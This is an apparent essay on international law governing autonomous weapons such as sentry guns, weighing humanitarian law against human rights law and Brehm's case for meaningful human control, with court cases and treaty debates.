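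Khachatryan was premature in thinking that the judgment had closed the loophole. Three months later, in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights again found no jurisdiction during the five days of active fighting in 2008, when a photojournalist was killed. It did find that Russia had failed to investigate his death properly.

When a state installs and programs a gun in advance, that looks much more like planning than chaos, which helps the farmer's family. But the July judgment concerned extensive military attacks, so the judges did not have to decide whether a single burst from a border gun would be enough.

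### Whether a machine can start a war

Suppose the same gun kills two of the neighbouring state's border guards in peacetime. If this starts an international armed conflict, IHL begins to apply and each side's soldiers become lawful targets for the other.

The threshold for an international armed conflict is low. *International and non-international armed conflicts* quotes the leading formula from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which says that a conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States". Most scholars require no minimum duration or intensity, but the paper also notes that the ICRC excludes mistakes and acts that individuals commit without authority.

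Brehm relied on a 2015 University of Geneva doctoral thesis by Djemila Carron, who argued that the force must cause physical harm and have a direct causal link to a state's intention to fight another state (*animus belligerendi*). States usually express this intention in orders to their agents. Carron thought that laying a mine does not start a war, and that its later explosion may not either, because the link to the original decision may be too remote.

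Brehm applied the same reasoning to the sentry gun. Because it was installed to control a border and nobody decided to attack the neighbouring state, the deaths do not start an armed conflict, and human rights law continues to govern the shooting. She added that any doubt about whether an armed conflict exists should be resolved in favour of peace. The state that deployed the gun may still have broken the rules on the use of force between states.

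A test of intention is hard to apply because governments can lie about their intentions. The ICRC's *How is the term armed conflict defined in international humanitarian law* quotes an older commentary that prefers "armed conflict" to "war" because a state can always pretend that its hostile act was merely a police action. A government that wanted to kill border guards could set the gun's range slightly too wide and blame the software. Brehm's rule is workable only if investigators can infer intention from evidence such as the gun's settings or the government's failure to switch it off after the first deaths.

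The neighbour cannot wait for that investigation. Carron accepted that a state under attack may presume the attack is intentional, and Brehm acknowledged a real risk of escalation. If the neighbour's army deliberately shoots back, the machine's shots will have led to a war even though they did not legally start one.

Scholars still disagree about the threshold. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) describe the "first shot" formula as the dominant interpretation, but argue that a state's targeted killing of military personnel in a third state does not automatically start an international armed conflict. Their argument gives Brehm only limited support, because it relies on humanity and the purpose of the Geneva Conventions and concerns deliberate killings.

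### Whether a shot belongs to the hostilities

Once a war is under way, some uses of force are part of it and others are ordinary policing. Brehm's argument about how to tell them apart has four steps:

1. The rules on hostilities govern an act of force only if it has a belligerent nexus, which means that its design is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.
2. A machine has no intentions, so this design must come from a person.
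3. Nobody decides on an autonomous weapon's individual shots, so lawyers have to look for the person's purpose in the decision to activate it.
4. If nobody activated the weapon to fight the enemy, lawyers cannot presume a nexus for its later shots, and the law enforcement standard governs them.

The first step is conventional, and the second is hard to dispute for a sentry gun. The third is weaker, because people can change their purpose after they switch a weapon on. The fourth is also hasty, because lawyers who cannot presume a nexus might still prove one from other evidence.

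Brehm accepted that if a party activates the weapon to fight the enemy, lawyers can presume that its later shots have a nexus with the armed conflict. But she argued that a state can no longer follow the rules on hostilities where it has enough control over the people and the place to use graduated force, as police officers do. Lawyers disagree about this limit. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, control over the circumstances is relevant, but most experts at an ICRC meeting in 2012 thought the status, function or conduct of the person under fire was decisive.

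Suppose an army at war switches on a sentry gun at an airbase to keep out enemy raiders. On the first night, the gun fires on an enemy patrol cutting through the fence. The army activated the gun for this purpose, so there is a belligerent nexus, and IHL allows the army to attack the patrol's members because they are enemy soldiers.

On the second night the gun fires on a smuggler crossing the airfield with a load of cigarettes. Shooting him does nothing to defeat the enemy, so Brehm's presumption cannot settle the case, even though it seems to cover this shot because the army's purpose has not changed since it switched the gun on. The Yugoslavia tribunal looked at indicators such as whether the victim belonged to the opposing party and whether the act served a military campaign. Both fit the patrol, but neither fits the smuggler. Guards who control the base could also arrest him, so Brehm's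 limit, unlike the argument about activation, would make this a case of law enforcement.

Shooting him would also be unlawful under IHL, since he is a civilian, but the army would have a better excuse. It could argue that anyone who breaches an airbase fence at night during a war reasonably looks like a raider. Under human rights law, it would need good reason to believe that this man was about to kill or seriously injure somebody.

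Brehm's argument gives a stranger result if the army had switched the gun on before the war to stop thieves and left it running. If the gun then fired on the enemy patrol, the law enforcement standard would apply, and the army would have to justify lethal force against each soldier. But a supervisor who sees the patrol on a screen and deliberately leaves the gun on is arguably now using it to fight the war, so the argument is most convincing for a gun that nobody is watching.

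It is also unclear when an attack by such a gun begins. The drafters of Additional Protocol I reportedly considered that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On that reading, each detection could be a separate attack, and Brehm thought IHL rules would leave little or no room for autonomous weapons. Others hold that the attack begins when the gun is activated and includes everything it might later hit. The commander would then have to make the legal assessment before either the patrol or the smuggler appeared. Brehm worried that this reading would let the concept of an attack keep expanding, and wanted limits on the area and duration of a single attack.

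### Knowing in time which rules apply

Brehm concluded from these disputes that the people who use an autonomous weapon need enough control to recognise in time when the rules on hostilities no longer apply, and to change what the weapon does. At the airbase, for example, someone has to learn that the second intruder is a smuggler before the gun fires.

Alexander Leveringhaus and Giacca had suggested in 2014 that armies might avoid the problem by programming the weapon to follow the stricter human rights rules at all times, using it only where one body of law clearly applied, or keeping it for hostilities. Brehm doubted that anyone could turn a whole body of law into software, and pointed out that human rights law is not always stricter. It permits lethal force against anyone if this is absolutely necessary, whereas IHL forbids direct attacks on some groups even then. An army that uses the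 weapon only where the applicable law is clear also needs someone to notice when that changes.

This requirement does not by itself mean a person must approve every shot. A guard who can follow an intruder's slow approach on camera and lock the gun would probably meet it.

### Whether the law of war should prevail

Many lawyers would object that Brehm makes wartime law too complicated. Under the principle of *lex specialis*, a more specific rule prevails over a general one. These lawyers would argue that IHL should govern weapons in war because states wrote it for war, and that soldiers should not have to work out which of two legal systems applies while responding to an intruder.

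Brehm replied that IHL displaces particular human rights requirements and leaves the rest in force. A state at war must still investigate suspicious deaths, for example. The European Court took a similar approach in July 2025. As Khachatryan reports, it held that IHL never applies "to the complete exclusion of the Convention's human rights guarantees". The judges used a test from IHL when they considered the right to life of the passengers on Flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. They asked whether the attackers had taken all feasible precautions.

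That is a good answer to anyone who thinks human rights law disappears in wartime. It is less clear what follows where IHL has no rule, as may be the case for human control of weapons. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that machines might follow IHL better than soldiers do. They still object to such machines because IHL permits soldiers to kill enemies but never obliges them to. A soldier who finds an enemy bathing in a river can decide not to shoot, while an army of machines might kill whenever the law allows it. They find some support for a requirement of human control in IHL's general principle of humanity, and more in human rights law, which protects dignity and personal autonomy.

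Shany and Shereshevsky accept that lawyers should first try to reconcile international humanitarian law (IHL) with human rights law, and that if this fails during hostilities, IHL usually prevails as the more specific. But some scholars already treat human rights law as the more specific law on privacy and data protection, because IHL has few rules on them. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the same is true of human control. IHL neither requires nor rejects it, so there is no conflict, and human rights law can fill the gap.

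A military lawyer could reply that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that no rule makes the legality of a weapon depend on specific authorisation. Human rights law would overcome this argument only if it clearly required human control, and Shany and Shereshevsky admit that it is doubtful whether it does. In its 2018 comment, the Human Rights Committee opposes developing or using autonomous weapons unless somebody has established that their use respects the right to life, but it does not decide whether such use can. Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that strong enough reasons could override a requirement of human control, including evidence that the machines comply with IHL better than people do. A state with such evidence could still defend the use of a sentry gun that fires without human control.

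## When force must be justified person by person, and what human control that requires

If human rights law governs a shot from a sentry gun, the state must meet the same standard as a police officer who fires a pistol. The usual statement of that standard is Principle 9 of the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in 1990. Officers may use firearms against people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger or prevent that person's escape. Even then, they may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient, and they may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The Principles are not a treaty, but human rights courts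 draw on them when interpreting the right to life.

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas treated policing briefly, while Brehm devoted most of her fifth chapter to it. She argued that the right to life creates a duty to individuate: a state must justify force against each particular person in the circumstances of the moment. But the people who set up an autonomous weapon fix a target profile in advance. Brehm concluded that the scope for using such weapons lawfully in law enforcement is "extremely limited".

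### A prisoner on the fence

Suppose a prison installs a sentry gun that fires at any human shape climbing the outer fence, and an unarmed man serving two years for burglary starts to climb. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may use force to prevent the escape of someone lawfully detained. But the prison cannot justify shooting this man, because he is not threatening anybody. As Brehm read the case law, there must be an imminent threat to life, even if holding fire means that the person gets away.

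The engineers could narrow the profile by giving the gun a facial recognition camera and access to the prison's records, so that it fired only at convicted murderers. That would still be targeting by category, because a conviction ten years ago does not show that the man on the fence is about to kill somebody tonight.

They could narrow it again, to a murderer who is pointing a pistol at a guard. A human guard might lawfully shoot this man, but Brehm would still object that the decision to shoot was made too early. The man may drop the pistol, or it may be painted wood, and she held that a person must stay actively engaged in every use of force to notice such things. She also pointed out that a state that replaces its guards with machines loses its best reason for shooting, because there may be no guard at the fence for the prisoner to threaten.

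She left open one narrow possibility, taken from Heyns. If a hostage-taker shows his face too briefly for a police sniper to react, the police might let a machine choose the instant to fire, provided they supervise it throughout and can be sure it will hit the hostage-taker and not, say, a hostage forced to hold a weapon.

The answer is much the same if the fence surrounds a prisoner-of-war camp. The Third Geneva Convention, which is part of IHL, treats shooting at escaping prisoners as an extreme measure and requires a warning first. A machine can issue a warning, so this requirement alone would not rule out the gun. But the Red Cross commentary on the convention says that guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses an established "death line". The example helps Brehm because a state cannot avoid this rule by arguing that IHL displaces human rights law in wartime.

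### What courts have decided about automated killing

Courts had issued few judgments about automated killing by 2017, so Brehm had to rely mainly on cases about mines and about soldiers who shot people at boundaries.

Between 1961 and 1989 East Germany secured its border with West Germany with armed guards, mines and what official documents called automatic-fire systems. These systems were fragmentation mines mounted on the fence and set off by a trip wire, though many people imagined automated guns. The former head of the border troops later defended the mines before the UN Human Rights Committee. He argued that international law had not prohibited them, that fences and warning signs had kept people out, and that the mines were a precaution against a NATO attack. Brehm was struck by how closely these arguments resembled the case for autonomous sentry guns.

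In 2001, in a related case about East Germany's political leaders, the European Court of Human Rights found a flagrant breach of human rights, objecting to the devices' "automatic and indiscriminate effect" and to the categorical orders given to the guards. However, the judges were considering whether Germany could punish the leaders for the deaths. The border had also trapped almost a whole population, whereas a prison holds people lawfully. The judgment is therefore better authority against categorical orders to kill than against automation itself.

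A 2006 judgment is closer to the sentry gun. Turkish security forces had laid anti-personnel mines around their station, and a boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the minefield and lost a leg. The forces had fenced the area, put up signs and warned the nearby village. The Court called this "clearly insufficient", since the mines were on the village's grazing land, and held that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life although he survived. It did not object to the aim of protecting the station, and Brehm accepted that human rights law does not completely rule out automated kill zones. She inferred that a state must keep out everyone who would trigger the weapon but whom it may not lawfully kill. She admitted that the judgment is weaker authority because the Court cited a treaty that did not exist at the time of the events.

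A gun that could recognise a shepherd boy would make this duty easier to fulfil. In reply, Brehm cited the Court's cases from the buffer zone that divides Cyprus. One victim was a Cypriot guard who had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. The authorities had to show that lethal force was absolutely necessary against each person, even one who had ignored a warning, seemed to be armed or wore an enemy uniform. Engineers could include all three features in a target profile, and those at DoDaam, which made the Super aEgis II, hoped to identify enemies by their uniforms. The Cyprus cases are the best support for the duty to assess each person individually, but the shooters were human soldiers, so the Court had no reason to consider whether a machine could make that assessment.

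### Weapons sold as "non-lethal"

The prison might replace the gun with pepper spray. Manufacturers already advertised robots that would intercept intruders and hold them until guards arrived. One patrol robot, the SCOUT, had disabled an intruder with pepper spray after he refused a human controller's commands. Another, the RiotBot, could fire more than 700 pepper-filled plastic balls a minute.

Brehm objected to the label because a weapon's effects also depend on how people use it and on who is hit. Pepper spray may do little lasting harm to a healthy man on the ground but could kill a man with asthma at the top of a six-metre fence. The European Court has applied the right to life to a demonstrator's death from a tear-gas grenade, and has treated serious injuries from such grenades as inhuman treatment. Stopping people also affects their freedom of movement, and severe enough restraint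 becomes a deprivation of liberty, which brings more extensive duties. The Court treats the difference as one of degree, so somebody has to judge each case. In one case from Azerbaijan, airport officials held a passenger because of a database error, and an officer's intervention put it right.

From this Brehm concluded that a "non-lethal" sentry needs essentially the same individual human control as a lethal one. This is persuasive for pepper spray but seems too strict for milder measures. A locked turnstile also stops everybody by category, and few people would demand an officer at each one. Her own reasoning allows for this distinction, since she accepted that a state's duties vary with what the measure does to people.

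### Targeting by category in war

In hostilities, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of their status, which leaves more room for the lawful use of autonomous weapons. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, Brehm accepted that a tank-hunting weapon could arguably be lawful within a small area and a short period. That argument weakens as the area, the period or the target profile expands, and it is weakest when the profile includes human shapes. She noted that in the 1970s states rejected proposals to list categories of legitimate targets and chose a definition that requires attackers to consider the circumstances.

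Schmitt and Thurnher thought that human decisions made well before an attack could satisfy the duty to take precautions. Brehm preferred two stricter readings of that duty. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued that nobody can determine in advance what will be reasonable or feasible, so it is unlawful to leave final targeting decisions to a program that people cannot alter in real time. Peter Margulies did not require people to authorise each target, but he wanted limits of time and place, and frequent checks and adjustments. Brehm concluded that people should exercise "active and constant" control over each attack, which she defined as continuous or at least frequent and periodic.

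That definition covers very different practices. An operator who checks on a tank-hunting aircraft every thirty seconds might see a school bus approaching, while one who checks every twenty minutes would probably learn of it only after an attack. She does not specify an interval in her conclusions, and a single number would hardly suit both a fast missile and a slow patrol vehicle. She was also less certain than her summary suggests. In the concluding chapter she writes that the duty to take precautions "arguably" calls for this control, but in the key messages at the front she writes that people "must" exercise it.

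She argued more convincingly that if a machine attacks civilians without warning, the state cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody was there to warn them, because it chose to have nobody there. She added that sentry systems record a lot of video, so courts could reasonably expect more care from a state that uses them.

### Choosing targets by profile

Brehm also objected to the way software selects people, whatever the outcome. A weapon that identifies suspected fighters by their habits depends on surveillance of the whole population they live among, whereas a gun that fires at movement on a fence needs little information about anyone. Courts had already restricted such surveillance. In 2016 the European Union's Court of Justice held that even the fight against terrorism could not by itself justify storing everybody's traffic and location data indiscriminately.

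Profiling infers what one person will do from what other people with similar characteristics have done. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a police search for hidden terrorists that screened between 200,000 and 300,000 people by criteria such as age, faith and country of birth. It held that such a search required a concrete threat, not just a general fear of terrorism. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had acted unlawfully when it took measures against a human rights activist because his name was in a database of potential extremists. If a profile cannot justify a search or an arrest, it is hard to see how it could justify lethal force.

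Profiles also misidentify some people, and whoever sets up the weapon has to choose how many errors to tolerate. Suppose a system labels people as fighters and is wrong about one in a hundred. Brehm thought it worse to accept such a rate in advance than to order shelling with inaccurate artillery. The system selects the misidentified person as its target, whereas a stray shell misses the target it was meant to hit. The difference is not obvious, because an artillery commander also knows roughly how many shells will miss.

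An accurate machine might avoid all of these problems, but Brehm believed that another wrong would remain, which she called "calculated blindness" to individual circumstances. She compared it with the mandatory death penalty. Courts in several countries have struck down laws that imposed death automatically for certain crimes, and the US Supreme Court complained in 1976 that such a law treated people as members of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". The courts objected that nobody had considered whether each particular person should die, and this objection applied even if the person was guilty.

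The comparison works well for the prison fence, where human rights law demands exactly that consideration, but less well in war, where IHL permits targeting by category. It also doesn't settle what to think of a machine that could assess each person's conduct as carefully as a good police officer. Brehm would deny that a machine can do this, since she held that software calculates and only people make legal judgements. Readers who think a correct and well-explained result is enough will not accept that premise.

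Brehm's argument from the right to a remedy does not depend on any view about what machines can think. After a state kills someone, it must investigate in a way that can determine whether the force was justified. If nobody can explain why the system classified the person as a threat, the investigation will fail even if the classification was correct. Brehm inferred that using such a system would violate the right to life. She also argued, by analogy with secret surveillance cases, that people living within a weapon's range should be able to challenge it in court before it has shot anybody. The first objection would not apply to an accurate weapon whose classifications people could explain, but people within its range could still challenge it in court.

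### Five requirements and a proposed rule

The control that Brehm asked for comes to five requirements. The people who use an autonomous weapon must:

1. keep enough control to determine in time which body of law applies, and adapt the operation;
2. stay involved in the selection of targets, so that they can explain the reasoning behind a particular decision;
3. be personally, actively and continuously engaged in every use of force outside hostilities;
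4. exercise active and constant control over every attack in hostilities;
5. limit each attack in space and time, so that they can recognise changes and adjust.

The example of landmines shows that she meant something less than total control. A mine explodes without anybody deciding that it should, yet a 1996 protocol to the CCW allows states to use mines if they record where they are, fence and mark the area, and clear them later. Many states then decided that these measures did not control the harm to civilians well enough, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines. People can therefore change their view of how much control is enough. That is a reason to write the standard down, but a written standard may also prove too weak.

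Brehm recommended an explicit legal duty of meaningful human control. She had declared her sympathy for a preventive ban but did not ask for one in her conclusions. In *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, the campaigner Boillot (2014) had already told a meeting in Geneva that human control was implicit in existing law but that no rule expressly required it. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control, though its comments do not bind states.

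### The case against a new rule

The United Kingdom told the CCW meeting in 2016 that IHL had coped with earlier changes in military technology and could cope with automation. In a "compliance-based" paper submitted to the same meeting, Switzerland, which funded the study, found "a manifest presumption of human agency" in a range of IHL provisions. This finding is close to Brehm's view of what the law already assumes, and it leaves open whether states should make the presumption explicit in a treaty. Swiss politicians disagreed about this. According to the Geneva Academy's launch announcement, two motions in the Swiss parliament called for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons.

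In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), Anderson, Reisner and Waxman gave the fullest argument against a ban, which they called misguided. They treated requiring a minimum level of human control as another form of ban, so their objections also apply to Brehm's proposal. They too wrote from a particular standpoint, since Reisner had headed the Israeli military's international law department.

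Their most practical objection is that nobody can separate the weapons a ban would forbid from those it would allow. If engineers can build a weapon with a human override, they can probably reprogram it to work without one, and an outside observer could not tell the difference without knowing how the army trains and supervises its operators. A ban would be easy to evade, and states that ignored it would gain an advantage. Brehm's approach avoids part of this problem because it regulates how people use force and does not need a list of forbidden machines. But it is no easier to enforce, because an inspector who examines a sentry gun cannot tell whether anybody was watching its screen the night before.

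Anderson and colleagues also argued that automation can protect civilians by shortening the time between identifying a target and hitting it, which makes it less likely that the target has moved or that civilians have come close. They cited the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to attack mobile vehicles accurately in towns. Delay is a real drawback of human control when people have to approve each shot. It matters less when a supervisor can only interrupt, provided that the supervisor is fast enough.

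Anderson and colleagues wrote that people may not always be able to understand how autonomous systems make decisions, and Brehm quoted the sentence with approval. Anderson and colleagues considered this tolerable because soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand, and need to know only what it can do and where its limits are. Brehm considered it a reason not to use the weapon, since a state has to explain a particular death. A general knowledge of the system's limits may be enough for a commander deciding whether to launch it, but it would not help an investigator who has to find out why the system shot one man but not the man beside him.

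Anderson and colleagues were writing about armed conflict, so their confidence in the law that governs it does not answer Brehm's objections to the gun on the prison fence.

### From human control to a ban on targeting people

*Targeting people* (2019), a policy note Brehm wrote for the advocacy organisation Article 36, goes further than her 2017 briefing and calls for a prohibition on using autonomous weapons to target people. It covers hostilities, where the briefing had left some room for targeting by category, and it proposes a new rule without claiming that existing law contains one.

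The note separates two objections that overlap in the briefing. One is that autonomous weapons may target the wrong people, and the other is that their way of targeting people may be objectionable whatever its results. Brehm had come to think that campaigners relied too much on the danger of error, because their opponents could always promise a better machine or clear everyone out of the area. But when an army clears an area by declaring it a danger zone, people found inside may have to show that they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to show that they are.

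States have set precedents for a ban on targeting people by banning anti-personnel mines, which they treat differently from other landmines, and lasers designed to blind people. Such a ban would also be easier to apply than a standard of "frequent" control, since it depends only on whether a weapon's target profile includes human shapes. But it would not protect the crew inside a tank or people in the house next to it. Article 36 therefore considered the ban insufficient by itself and also wanted human control over weapons aimed at objects.

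States had not agreed on such a treaty after ten years of talks under the CCW. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article supporting one, describes a growing consensus in 2023 and 2024 on the need for binding rules, and strong support for a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The Red Cross was still asking for a treaty in 2026.

A CCW protocol could require human control over the tank-hunting aircraft but not over the gun on the prison fence, where Brehm's requirements are strictest. The CCW covers weapons as means of warfare and excludes their use in riots and law enforcement, even during an armed conflict. The General Assembly has no such restriction and could take up both weapons.
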